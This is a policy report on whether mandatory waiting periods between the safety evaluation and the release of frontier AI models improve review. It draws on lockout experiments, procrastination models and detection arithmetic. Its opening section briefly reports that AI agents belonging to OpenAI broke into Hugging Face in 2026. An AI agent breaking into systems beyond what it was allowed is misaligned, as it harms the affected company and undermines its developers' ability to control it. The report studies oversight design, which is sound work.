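# Mandatory waiting periods between safety evaluation and frontier AI release: do they improve review?

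## What a waiting period before release is

A mandatory waiting period is a rule that sets a fixed minimum time between the safety evaluation of a new AI model and the decision to release it. The wait is the same length whatever the evaluation finds. The rule would apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies can build. Legislators have imposed similar waits on other decisions, such as handgun purchases in some American states, but no AI laboratory is known to have tried one.

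Interest in the idea grew in 2026. In July, AI agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the news set off a wave of admissions about similar misbehaviour. Rules and proposals from that year include waiting periods of 14, 30 and 45 days. The hope is that people with more time will find more flaws, but they may simply do the same work later.

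### From finished model to launch

No single sequence of steps binds every company. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's frontier AI law leaves companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. Anthropic was the first to publish a safety framework of this type, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the general process most clearly because it assigns each step to somebody. Those roles may change, as Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that a new version was in preparation.

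Company staff begin with a safety evaluation, which tests the model for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weaknesses in its safeguards. Most of OpenAI's ability tests are automated, and staff decide in advance what score would suggest that a model has crossed a danger threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or the automation of AI research. They test a variant that rarely refuses requests, to find out what a determined misuser could extract. If they need more evidence, they can add what OpenAI calls deep dives: attempts by experts to provoke dangerous output, or laboratory ("wet-lab") studies. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better methods may later draw out more.

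Staff then write up the results. At OpenAI, a Capabilities Report covers what the model can do, and a Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. Anthropic's equivalent is the Risk Report. A safety case is a more demanding form of write-up. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" and treats them as a goal to work towards.

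The reports go to an internal review body. At OpenAI, this is the Safety Advisory Group. Top management appoints its members, who are leaders from several parts of the company, for one-year terms. The group can recommend concluding that the model has not crossed a threshold, doing a deep dive, accepting the safeguards as sufficient, or requiring stronger ones.

Outside testers become involved at different stages, often at the company's discretion. OpenAI commits to using them when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and they are "available and feasible". In November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that the four organisations receive access to unfinished models, source code, monitoring systems and engineers. Governments also test models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for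 federal review, but neither side has to publish the results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Under a change Anthropic made in April 2026, a trust that helps govern the company may request outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers.

Management decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes this decision and accepts any remaining risk. Management can decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. The company then releases the model, often in stages, first to a few partners, then to paying customers, and then to everyone.

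By the time a model is released publicly, the company may have been using it for some time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, internal deployment (employees using the model for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. A waiting period only before public release would not delay internal deployment.

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets no minimum time for any of this, and it includes a fast track for urgent cases. Release schedules seem to push the company towards faster review. It justified its automated tests partly by the growing frequency of its releases, and The Decoder noted reports, from shortly before the framework appeared, that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4.

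### Four delays that are easy to confuse

A waiting period sets the minimum time before anyone may release or deploy a model, though reviewers may take longer. For example, the LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes barring a company from using a new model internally, except for safety testing, until a set number of days after it files a fingerprint of the exact model with an auditor. The number would start at 10 and might rise to 90.

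An access window is a period during which outsiders may test a model before release, usually with a maximum length. The leading example is the American executive order of June 2026, under which developers may volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days. Testers who finish on day four can stop then. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the order contains no authority to delay or block a release and no penalty for developers that don't take part. Even so, the maximum can become a delay in practice once companies plan around it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the full 30 days.

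A review deadline requires reviewers to decide by a set date. Drug regulators have worked under such deadlines for decades. The closest thing in AI is a clause in a draft bill that Anthropic has promoted in Washington. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, an outside evaluator who sees an imminent catastrophic danger would have 72 hours to report it to the Department of Commerce. A federal judge, not the evaluator, would decide whether to halt the release. Because a deadline can shorten a review and a waiting period can lengthen one, evidence about deadlines applies only indirectly to waiting periods.

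A conditional hold lasts until a stated problem is fixed, however long that takes. OpenAI is holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. Anthropic's original policy contained a general promise of this kind, to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

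The length of a delay does not show which of these arrangements caused it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) mentions a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control order and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, both in a period when federal review had no defined timelines. Neither was a waiting period in the sense used here, because no rule had fixed a minimum length in advance. The difference between a waiting period and a conditional hold matters most for what follows. A waiting period applies even when nobody has found a problem that would justify a hold, in the hope that extra time will reveal one.

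### The same release with and without a wait

In a hypothetical fast release, the tests end on day 0, the report is ready on day 5, the review body meets and management decides on day 7, and the model launches on day 9. Now suppose a 14-day waiting period starts when the company files the report.

| Step | No waiting period | 14 days from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Tests end | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| Report ready | Day 5 | Day 5 |
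| Review body meets | Day 7 | Any day from 7 to 19 |
| Decision | Day 7 | Day 19 at the earliest |
| Launch | Day 9 | Day 21 |

The rule requires a 14-day wait but delays the launch by 12 days, because two of the 14 were already in the schedule. The delay depends heavily on when the clock starts. If it started at the end of the tests, management could decide on day 14 and the delay would be 7 days. If it started at the meeting on day 7, the delay would be the full 14.

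In principle, members of the review body gain the most from the waiting period, because they have up to fourteen days with the report instead of two. But they are senior people with other jobs. Suppose that without the wait, each of them would have spent six hours on the report on days 5 and 6. Under the rule, they could spend twenty hours on it, or the same six hours on days 17 and 18. They could also keep to the original schedule, meet on day 7, and do no more work on the file until day 19.

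The testing staff could rerun automated tests, look into odd results and try harder to draw out hidden abilities, provided their managers had not already moved them to the next model. This extra work is useful if a single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. The wait helps longer studies little, since a wet-lab study is unlikely to fit into two weeks unless someone has prepared it beforehand. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI occupies a team of six for four months. annawang expects the gap between the wait and the time testing needs to grow, because some faults of more capable models appear only over long tasks, with memory, or when many copies work together, and so suggests lengthening the wait over time.

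Outside critics benefit from the added days only if they have something to read. OpenAI has normally published its reports at launch, which in this calendar is day 21, after the wait is over. Its employees are better placed because they can ask for a summary of the test results and of the review body's recommendation, and can raise concerns. The board's committee can read the material during the wait, but if the board acts only once there is a decision to reverse, it has two days before launch under either schedule.

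Engineers could spend the waiting period strengthening safeguards, but if they alter the system on day 12, the evidence from day 0 no longer describes exactly what customers will get. Restarting the clock after every change would discourage late repairs, but untested changes would get through if it never restarted. annawang lists which version starts the clock as one of the rule's settings, and one option is any version "sufficiently similar" to the one the company finally deploys. Customers also wait longer for repairs. Hayes and colleagues point out that a security flaw in the current model persists through a hold even when the next model already contains the fix.

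### What the delay might be for

One purpose of a waiting period is to let reviewers read the evidence more closely, which only requires that they use the time. Another is to allow tests that take longer than the company would otherwise permit, in which case the length of the wait should depend on how long the tests take. Fourteen days is enough for a second round of expert probing but not for tests that take four months, as Apollo's did.

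A delay might also let outsiders object before the model is in use. For that to happen, the developer must publish early, or at least give outsiders early access, and make someone on its staff responsible for answering objections.

A waiting period could also improve decisions by relieving launch pressure, even if reviewers read nothing more. On the nine-day schedule, a reviewer who asks for one more test on day 7 is the person holding up the launch. In its framework, OpenAI asks its review body to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". With a compulsory wait, the launch cannot happen before day 21, so a week-long test requested on day 7 would not delay it. Whether reviewers would speak up more readily is an open question.

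Some advocates want slower development for its own sake. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a halt to AI development but argues that the industry must "slow down enough to navigate it safely". The principles for legislation in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. annawang relates the waiting period to a more drastic idea from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which AI systems could assist AI research only if their training ended at least nine months earlier. A wait with this aim succeeds if it slows development, even if nobody reads the evaluation report during that time. Its merits depend on competition and the pace of research, which have little to do with the quality of review. The rest of this report therefore focuses mainly on reading, testing, outside objection and launch pressure.

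For those four purposes, the central question is whether added days become added review hours, meaning hours of attention that reviewers spend on the case, and whether those hours change decisions. Twelve extra days may add no review hours, particularly where several people share the review and each leaves the closer reading to the others. Or they may add forty hours, after which management still launches the same model with the same safeguards. A changed decision could be a refusal, a repaired safeguard, a smaller first group of users or one more test before launch.

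## Theory: when added days become added attention

A reviewer who has to wait can keep studying the case or turn to something else. The clearest account of that choice comes from research on lockouts, which are waits, lasting seconds, during which a computer interface prevents its user from proceeding.

### Why people check during a pause

After a crash at Welwyn Garden City in 1935, British railways introduced a mechanical lockout called the Welwyn Winder. A signalman had to turn its handle for about two minutes before he could make a dangerous change to the signals, and he was supposed to think about the change as he wound. Gould, Cox and colleagues point out in *Now Check Your Input* (2016) that this worked only if he wasn't reading a newspaper at the same time.

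Their explanation of lockouts starts with planning. People normally plan an action until further thought would take more effort than it saves. During a lockout they can't act anyway, so they lose almost nothing by thinking further, and even a small saving makes it worthwhile. The idea goes back to *Planning and the user interface* (O'Hara and Payne, 1999), which predicted that people would plan more when each move took more time or effort. When O'Hara and Payne made moves harder to undo, or locked the screen after every move, participants planned more and needed fewer moves.

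This explanation fits checking less well, because checking comes after the action, when there is no execution time left to save. Gould and colleagues expected people to check anyway, because a short lockout leaves them little else to do. If so, they should stop checking once they have something better to do. Switching tasks takes time and effort, since a person has to get into the new task and later remember where they left the old one. That uses up much of a pause of a few seconds but matters less in a longer one, so people switch when the pause is longer. Results from the laboratory and from online workers broadly fit this account.

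A little algebra shows what the account implies for longer waits. The formula and numbers here are illustrative and do not come from Gould and colleagues. Let a pause last L hours, let switching away and back cost s hours, and let an hour of checking be worth c to the reviewer and an hour of other work w. Switching pays when w(L − s) is greater than cL, which means when

L > s × w / (w − c).

If switching tasks takes half an hour and other work is worth twice as much as checking, the reviewer switches in any pause longer than one hour. If other work is worth only 10% more, the reviewer switches only in pauses longer than five and a half hours. Complex tasks take longer to leave and resume, and reviewing an evaluation report on a frontier model is surely complex. But even if switching took four hours, a reviewer who valued other work twice as highly as checking would switch in any pause longer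 than one working day.

A 14-day wait is therefore far too long to hold anyone's attention the way a six-second lockout can. The reviewer will keep checking only if checking is worth at least as much to them as their other work. That depends on how easy the evidence is to check and what they gain by being right.

Both matter in experiments on how people check AI output. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked 731 people to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the mazes were hard, participants accepted fewer wrong answers if the AI explained its answer, and the benefit was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. They also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers earned them more money. Paid volunteers solving mazes differ greatly from senior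 staff judging a launch, but the results suggest that a clearer report, or personal responsibility for missed flaws, could lead reviewers to check more without a waiting period.

### From review hours to flaws found

Suppose that a new model has one particular flaw, and that each hour of review has the same small chance of exposing it as long as it remains hidden. The detection probability, meaning the chance that the review finds a flaw that is there, is then

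P = 1 − e^(−kH),

where H is the number of review hours and k measures how easy the flaw is to find. The term e^(−kH) is the chance that the flaw is still hidden after H hours. In what follows k is 0.02 per hour, or roughly a 2% chance in each hour. The figure is purely illustrative, as no measurement of k for frontier models is known.

With this value, review has a 33% chance of finding the flaw in 20 hours, 55% in 40 hours and 70% in 60 hours. Each block of 20 hours adds less than the one before, with gains of 33, 22 and 15 percentage points.

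The example's value of k makes the case for more hours look stronger than most other values would. For an easy flaw, with k at 0.1, the first 20 hours already give an 86% chance of success, so 40 more hours can add only 13 points. For a very obscure flaw, with k at 0.002, the same 40 hours raise the chance from 4% to 11%. Extra hours help most with flaws of moderate difficulty. Going from 20 to 60 hours adds at most about 38 points, when k is near 0.027, and the example's gain of 37 points is close to that maximum.

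Some evidence suggests that people who spend longer looking for errors find more of them. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, paid students to proofread three tedious texts, each with 100 planted errors. In the 2024 draft of the study, among the 54 people who finished all three texts, each extra ten minutes they reported spending on a text was associated with finding about 1.4 more errors. The study did not assign reading times, so keener readers may have both stayed longer and read better. Those who found many errors in one text also tended to find many in the others, which suggests that k depends on the reviewer as well as on the flaw. It may well be zero for a reviewer who lacks the expertise to recognise a certain kind of flaw, in which case more time would not help.

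### Ten more days, spent in three ways

Suppose a reviewer has five working days with each model and spends four hours a day on it, or 20 hours in all. If a new rule lengthens the wait to 15 working days, the total hours spent on each model will depend on what the reviewer does with the ten added days.

| Situation | Hours per model | Chance of finding the flaw | Models under review at once |
|---|---|---|---|
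| 5-day wait | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| 15-day wait, four hours every day | 60 | 70% | 1 |
| 15-day wait, work starts in the last five days | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| 15-day wait, new model every five days, same staff | 20 | 33% | 3 |

The longer wait improves detection only if the reviewer keeps working four hours a day, and the 40 extra hours have to come out of other work. A reviewer who starts on day 11 does the same work ten days later than they would have under the old rule.

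When a new model arrives every five days, a longer review period doesn't give even a diligent reviewer more time for each model. By Little's law, a standard result in the study of queues, the average number of open cases in a steady system equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each case spends in review. At 0.2 models a day, a five-day review means one open case (0.2 × 5) and a 15-day review means three (0.2 × 15). With three open, the reviewer's four hours a day come to 80 minutes per model, or 20 hours over 15 days, the same total as in a five-day review.

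The queue takes time to build up, so an early trial of the rule could show an improvement that disappears by the third release. Suppose the reviewer has no backlog when the rule begins and always divides the day equally among the open models. The reviewer works on the first model alone for five days, then splits the time between two models, and then among three. The first model receives nearly 37 hours of review, and the chance of finding its flaw is 52%. The second receives about 23 hours. From the third onwards, every model is back to 20 hours and a 33% chance.

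Few companies, if any, release a frontier model every five days. With one release every 60 working days and a 15-day wait, an average of only 0.25 models would be in the waiting period at any time, and reviewers would seldom have to divide their attention between models. But reviewers also handle updates, incidents and safeguards for products already on sale. This work takes up the same hours, so the staff's total workload is a better guide to their available attention than the number of major launches.

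A company could also add review hours without adding days. Three reviewers working four hours a day would supply 60 hours in the original five days, if they divided the work well and none of them left it to the others. A longer wait has a clearer advantage when the reading must be done by one scarce specialist who can spare only a few hours a day.

### Slow tests and findings that change nothing

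The hours model leaves out tests that need calendar time. A laboratory study may have to wait for cultures to grow, and a test of an AI agent on a long task may run for days with only occasional checks by staff. Suppose such a test runs for ten working days and needs three hours of attention. Reviewers could not complete it in a five-day wait, however hard they worked, but they could in a 15-day wait, even though the extra days add hardly any review hours. They would still have to start it by day 5, so a reviewer who first opened the file on day 11 would be too late. The longer wait would not help with a 20-day test unless reviewers could start it before the wait began or delay the release until it finished.

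Finding a flaw isn't enough either, because somebody must be able and willing to act on it. In simple form,

value of delay = chance of finding × chance of acting × harm avoided − cost of delay.

The chance of finding a flaw here means the chance that the delay reveals one the shorter review would have missed, allowing for the possibility that none exists. The cost includes lost sales and the benefits customers go without, including repairs to the model they already use.

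For the reviewer who works throughout the 15 days, the longer wait raises the chance of finding a serious flaw, if one exists, by 37 percentage points. If the model has a 20% chance of such a flaw and management acts on half of the findings, the delay averts the harm in 0.20 × 0.37 × 0.50, or 3.7%, of launches. The delay is then worthwhile only if the harm avoided is more than about 27 times the cost of the delay. If management acts on one finding in ten, the harm must be more than about 135 times the cost. For the late starter, or for staff with three open models, the longer wait does not raise the chance of finding a flaw, so the extra ten days only add cost unless they help in some other way.

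A waiting period might improve decisions even if it didn't improve detection, by making management more willing to act on findings. Suppose, again with invented percentages, that reviewers still put in only 20 hours, but weaker launch pressure raises the chance that management acts on a finding from 50% to 80%. The share of flaws that reviewers find and management acts on would rise from about 16% to 26%. Sixty hours of review under the old launch pressure would raise it to 35%.

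Late work could have the opposite effect. If a reviewer finds a flaw on day 14, engineers have one day to repair it before the wait ends. By then the company may have scheduled the launch and may feel it has promised customers a release when the wait ends. Management could still extend the delay, but it would face much the same pressure as before the rule.

### Why work drifts to the end of a fixed period

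Reviewers can have good reasons to read the report late. If the developer is still changing the model, an early reader has to reread parts of the report. Outside testers may send results that show which parts need the most attention. Reviewers who read just before the meeting also remember more of the detail. A longer waiting period gives them more chance to choose a day when they are free.

Procrastination differs because the person would have preferred, in advance, to do the work sooner. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, explain it by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In their example, a person can do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. Asked in February, nearly everyone would choose the seven hours, but when 1 April comes, most people are inclined to put the work off.

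In the simplest version of their model, a person counts today's costs and benefits in full and multiplies all later ones by β, a number below 1. In February both dates are in the future, so β applies to both and seven hours is better than eight. On 1 April the seven hours count in full while the eight count as only 8β, so anyone whose β is below 7/8 will wait.

O'Donoghue and Rabin then consider a task that a person must do exactly once before a final date. In each period the person either does it or waits, and cannot commit to doing it on a later day. The person may be naive, believing they will be more patient next time, or sophisticated, knowing they won't be.

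In an example with invented numbers, a reviewer has three weeks to read an evaluation report closely. The reading would take 20 units of effort in the first week, 25 in the second and 32 in the third, when the reviewer must also prepare for the meeting. The benefit is the same in any week, and β is 0.7. In week one, a naive reviewer compares 20 now with 0.7 × 25, or 17.5, for next week, and waits. In week two, the reviewer compares 25 now with 0.7 × 32, or 22.4, and waits again. The reviewer therefore reads the report in week three, when it takes the most effort. A sophisticated reviewer with the same β foresees the second postponement and so compares reading in week one with reading in week three. Waiting until then feels like 22.4 units of effort, which is more than 20, so this reviewer starts at once.

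If the waiting period had lasted only one week, the naive reviewer would still have read the report. The two extra weeks lead to no additional reading and make the task more burdensome. Real reviewers can also skim the report in the last week and still attend the meeting, which the model rules out.

Interim deadlines seem like the obvious remedy because they prevent people from leaving everything to the last week. For more than twenty years, the best-known evidence for them was Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), which reported on 60 students who had three weeks to proofread three texts. It reported that students with evenly spaced weekly deadlines found the most errors, followed by those who set their own deadlines and then those with a single deadline at the end.

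That study can no longer support the claim, because *Psychological Science* retracted it on 2 September 2026. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* reports that Wertenbroch requested the retraction in July, and that the notice cited the failed replication by Hyndman and Bisin and posts by Data Colada, a blog that examines the data behind published studies. In *An Update*, a statement published that August, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" in the data and wrote that the records he still had could not answer the questions about them.

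For their replication, Hyndman and Bisin recruited 120 students and assigned 40 to each of three kinds of deadline. They paid 20 cents for every error found and deducted two dollars for every day a text was late. The kind of deadline made no significant difference to the number of errors found, the delays or the earnings. Fifty-one participants never handed in even the first text, and students with weekly deadlines handed in slightly fewer texts than those in the other two groups. Professional reviewers, who have colleagues and reputations to think about, would presumably drop out less often. Still, the experiment gives no reason to expect that weekly deadlines alone would make anyone read more closely.

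Deadlines can even do harm. The 2024 draft also describes an earlier experiment by the same two economists, in which participants got no credit for partial work, could not submit late, and did worse with deadlines than without. The economists attribute this to people misjudging how hard the work was, putting it off until the deadline was near, and then running out of time. Reviewers may be especially prone to this mistake, since they can't know how hard a hidden flaw is to find until they have found it.

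Whether interim dates help a safety review therefore depends on what reviewers must hand in. The reviewer who would otherwise start on day 11 would have to do some of the work earlier if a list of unexplained results were due on day 5 and the outcome of follow-up tests on day 10. Requiring only a progress note would change little. If staff are already reviewing three models at once, interim dates would add paperwork without giving any model more than 20 hours of review.

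An early date is useful for slow tests even if nobody procrastinates. With a ten-day test and a 15-day wait, reviewers must request the test by day 5 to have the result before the decision. They can't do that unless the company gives them the evidence at the start of the wait and keeps testing staff free to run it.

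## Experiments on short enforced pauses

The Welwyn Winder forced signalmen to pause decades before researchers tested a lockout on a computer. It was introduced because of a crash late on 15 June 1935, when an express for Leeds ran into the back of a Newcastle train (Ministry of Transport, 1935). A signalman had accepted the express onto a stretch of line that the Newcastle train still occupied. Two days after the crash, the minister told the House of Commons that 14 people had died (Hansard, 1935).

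The main remedy was an electrical lock known as Welwyn control, which prevented a signalman from accepting another train until track equipment had registered that the last one had passed. Sometimes the lock blocked trains unnecessarily, for example when a signalman had accepted a train that was then cancelled. Railway staff needed a way to release it, but a careless release could cause the accident the lock was meant to prevent. They used a device called the Winder. Lymm Observatory's *Welwyn release (manual time release)* describes how the signalman wound the handle until the letter N reappeared in a small window. On the Midland Railway, a signalman instead had to break a glass seal, or two signalmen had to operate a plunger together.

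The Winder delayed people only when they wanted to override a safety lock, whereas a waiting period would delay every new model. There is no known count of the mistakes the Winder prevented, so the evidence on short pauses comes from experiments.

### Checking numbers in a laboratory and online

Gould and colleagues wondered why the Winder's handle took two minutes to wind rather than one or three, and whether a longer wind made the signalman more likely to pick up his newspaper. To find out, they gave people a dull copying task and varied the length of the pause.

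In the first experiment, 33 psychology students in laboratory cubicles each copied 240 six-digit numbers from a list on a screen. After typing a number, the student pressed a key that moved it into a second box, with an instruction to check it. The confirm button then stayed disabled for zero, three or six seconds, depending on the student's group. People seldom mistype numbers, so the researchers planted errors. In 16 of the 240 trials, the software secretly swapped two of the middle digits as the number moved between boxes. The correct number stayed visible in the list throughout.

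| | No lockout | 3 seconds | 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Planted errors corrected | 60 of 176 (34%) | 109 of 176 (62%) | 105 of 160 (66%) |
| Own typing errors corrected | 30 of 64 (47%) | 50 of 59 (85%) | 60 of 78 (77%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts. Gould and colleagues report 51% for the students who corrected 30 of their 64 typing errors, but 30 out of 64 is 47%.

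All three groups were told to check, but the students who could move on at once missed two thirds of the planted errors. Those who had to pause for three seconds corrected nearly twice as large a share. Three more seconds made little difference, probably because comparing two six-digit numbers takes less than three seconds and the students had nothing else to check. The groups were small, and individual students missed anywhere from none to all 16 errors, so a few very careful or careless students could have shifted these percentages a good deal. The difference between no pause and three seconds is large enough to take seriously, but the differences between three and six seconds are too small.

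Telling people to check their work may achieve little by itself. Gould and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wiseman and others added a checking step to a number-entry task but did not force anyone to pause. Error rates did not fall.

None of the students left the task window during a lockout. Gould and colleagues suspected that the students checked their numbers because an experimenter had asked them to and they had nothing else to do in the cubicle, so the researchers repeated the test with people working on their own computers.

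For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 202 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and analysed the results of 195. Each worker copied 80 numbers, eight of which contained planted errors, and received two dollars for about 20 minutes of work. The researchers tried 101 lockout lengths, from zero to ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, with two workers at each length. The software recorded each time a worker switched to another browser tab or program.

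Only two workers were tested at each pause length, so detection rates for single lengths would mean little. Gould and colleagues therefore fitted curves to the whole range. The middle column below gives their predictions for switching. The right-hand column is calculated from their published coefficient for missed errors.

| Lockout length | Switches to other windows during lockouts, over 80 numbers | Planted errors missed, compared with no lockout |
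|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1 | 2% fewer |
| 3.1 seconds | 2 | 14% fewer |
| 4.6 seconds | 3 | 20% fewer |
| 6.5 seconds | 5 | 27% fewer |
| 9.0 seconds | 10 | 36% fewer |

Longer pauses led to more switching. They still reduced missed errors, but by much less than in the laboratory. On these curves, a six-second lockout cut missed errors by about a quarter online, compared with about half in the laboratory. Lockout length explained only 3% of the variation in missed errors between workers, down from 13% among the students. Workers differed far more for other reasons, with 49 spotting none of the planted errors and 37 correcting every one.

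Gould and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to task switching, which is plausible but uncertain. The workers made 880 switches during lockouts across about 15,600 trials, so at most 6% of trials involved one. More than half the workers never switched during a lockout, while 26 workers did so ten times or more. Such rare switches seem unlikely to have halved the benefit by themselves. The software could not detect workers who glanced at a phone or television, or who looked at the screen without reading the number. The researchers also did not test whether the workers who switched most missed the most errors.

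Most workers found the delay frustrating, and frustration rose with the length of the lockout. When asked whether they had used the pause to check their input, the workers most often chose "strongly agree", though a quarter of them had caught no planted error. A safety reviewer's report of having used a waiting period well is therefore weak evidence that the review improved. A list of the problems the reviewer found, or of the tests they requested, would be more informative.

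### Pauses that encourage planning

O'Hara and Payne tested the effect of a lockout after every move in the eight-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a frame until they are in order. The lockout increased planning. A further experiment found the same increase with a task resembling office administration, which suggests that the effect is not limited to puzzles. According to Gould and colleagues, the comparison was between lockouts of three and seven seconds.

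In these tasks, players who planned well made fewer moves and so spent less time locked out. A 14-day waiting period doesn't reward care in this way, because it lasts 14 days however careful the evaluation was. The incentive would be more similar if the clock restarted every time engineers changed the model, because a company could shorten the total delay by getting the model right before filing its report.

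In *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer* (1971), Seven, Boehm and Watson asked 20 people with varying experience to solve a planning problem on JOSS, an early interactive computer system. Eight could use the system freely, and the other twelve were locked out for several minutes after each set of results. Those with a five-minute lockout did better work in less total time than those with free access. An eight-minute lockout was disruptive, especially for experienced users.

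This is closer to safety testing than copying digits is. A tester who has just seen a set of results must decide what to try next, and a few minutes' thought may prevent a wasted run. Some participants had felt that the system was pressing them to respond before they were ready. But the experiment divided twelve people between the two lockout lengths, which is too few to establish that five minutes is good and eight is bad. The more useful finding may be that experienced users suffered most from the longer pause. They may have known what they wanted to do next and lost track of it while they waited. Seven and colleagues also found that people could improve their problem solving by holding back voluntarily, and that they remembered their own behaviour inaccurately.

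Brumby, Cox and colleagues (2013), in *Recovering from an interruption*, interrupted a routine data-entry task with demanding mental arithmetic and observed how people resumed. In one experiment, participants chose to resume more slowly, and made fewer mistakes, when a mistake would lose them more time. In another, the computer locked participants out for ten seconds after the interruption. They made significantly fewer errors on resuming, because the lockout prevented the quick, careless restarts that had caused many of the mistakes.

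Both a forced pause and a larger penalty for mistakes produced more careful work. A lockout has the advantage when people don't feel the consequences of their errors, which may well be true of a reviewer whose company wants to launch. The ten-second result concerns a specific moment, when someone is trying to remember where they were in a task. Reviewers also face that moment when they return to an evaluation report after a day of other work, and they would face it more often if a long wait led them to switch between jobs more.

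### Waiting for an AI's advice

Researchers have also used forced pauses to stop people from accepting an AI's recommendation too readily. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but the researchers had it misidentify the high-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

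Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with the AI's stated confidence. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first, called cognitive forcing functions. In one, the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked for it. Another required an initial answer, which the participant could then revise. The third made participants wait 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. A comparison group had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried two designs.

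The published figures combine the three forcing designs.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs chose the right ingredient more than three times as often as those who saw the advice at once, but they still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Over all the meals, they did no better than people who saw the advice at once, so they must have done somewhat worse on the three quarters of meals where the AI was right. Extra thought seems to have led some of them away from good advice. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that they chose the right ingredient in about 67% of these meals, compared with 72% among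 people who saw the advice at once.

It is unclear how much the 30-second wait contributed. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs but gave no separate result for the wait. With only three wrong suggestions per person in each design, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. All three designs might have helped equally, or most of the improvement might have come from the one that made people commit to an answer. Citing the combined figure as the effect of waiting would therefore be a mistake.

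The timing of the wait also matters. Participants looked at the photograph for 30 seconds before any advice appeared, and the researchers expected them to form their own view and then test the AI's explanation against it. A waiting period that starts when a company files its evaluation report reverses this order, because reviewers see the company's conclusion at the start. To match the experiment, the company would have to submit its test results first and its recommendation some days later.

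Participants rated the forcing designs slightly worse than the design that showed the advice at once, though the study again reports results only for the forcing designs combined. On a five-point scale, their rating of the system's complexity rose from 2.64 to 2.95. Their trust in the AI fell from 3.91 to 3.72 and their wish to use the system often from 3.78 to 3.62, but neither fall was statistically significant. Participants dealt best with wrong advice in the designs they trusted and liked least, so complaints from reviewers about a compulsory delay would not prove that it was failing.

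Buçinca and colleagues also asked how much each participant enjoyed demanding mental work. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers (the right removal and the right replacement) from 2% to 11% among people who enjoyed such work more. Among the others, the share went from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups improved substantially on the easier measure of removing the right ingredient, so the evidence is mixed on whether forced thinking mainly helps people who already like to think. Those who enjoyed demanding mental work more also disliked the designs more.

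### Getting used to a pause, and getting round it

Habituation, the fading of a response as something becomes familiar, could weaken any forced pause. A company's first compulsory wait would attract attention, but by the tenth it might be routine. In software, Gould and colleagues note that people often skip or ignore pop-up messages asking whether they are sure, and that Firefox instead makes users wait a moment before they install a potentially harmful extension.

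The experiments provide little evidence of how long the benefit of such a wait lasts. Gould and colleagues' laboratory sessions lasted 45 minutes and their online task about 20, while the meal study took 15 minutes on average. All three studies reported averages over many trials and did not compare early trials with late ones. A student who copied 240 numbers in one sitting went through the same pause far more times than a release reviewer would in a career, but in less than an hour and with nothing at stake.

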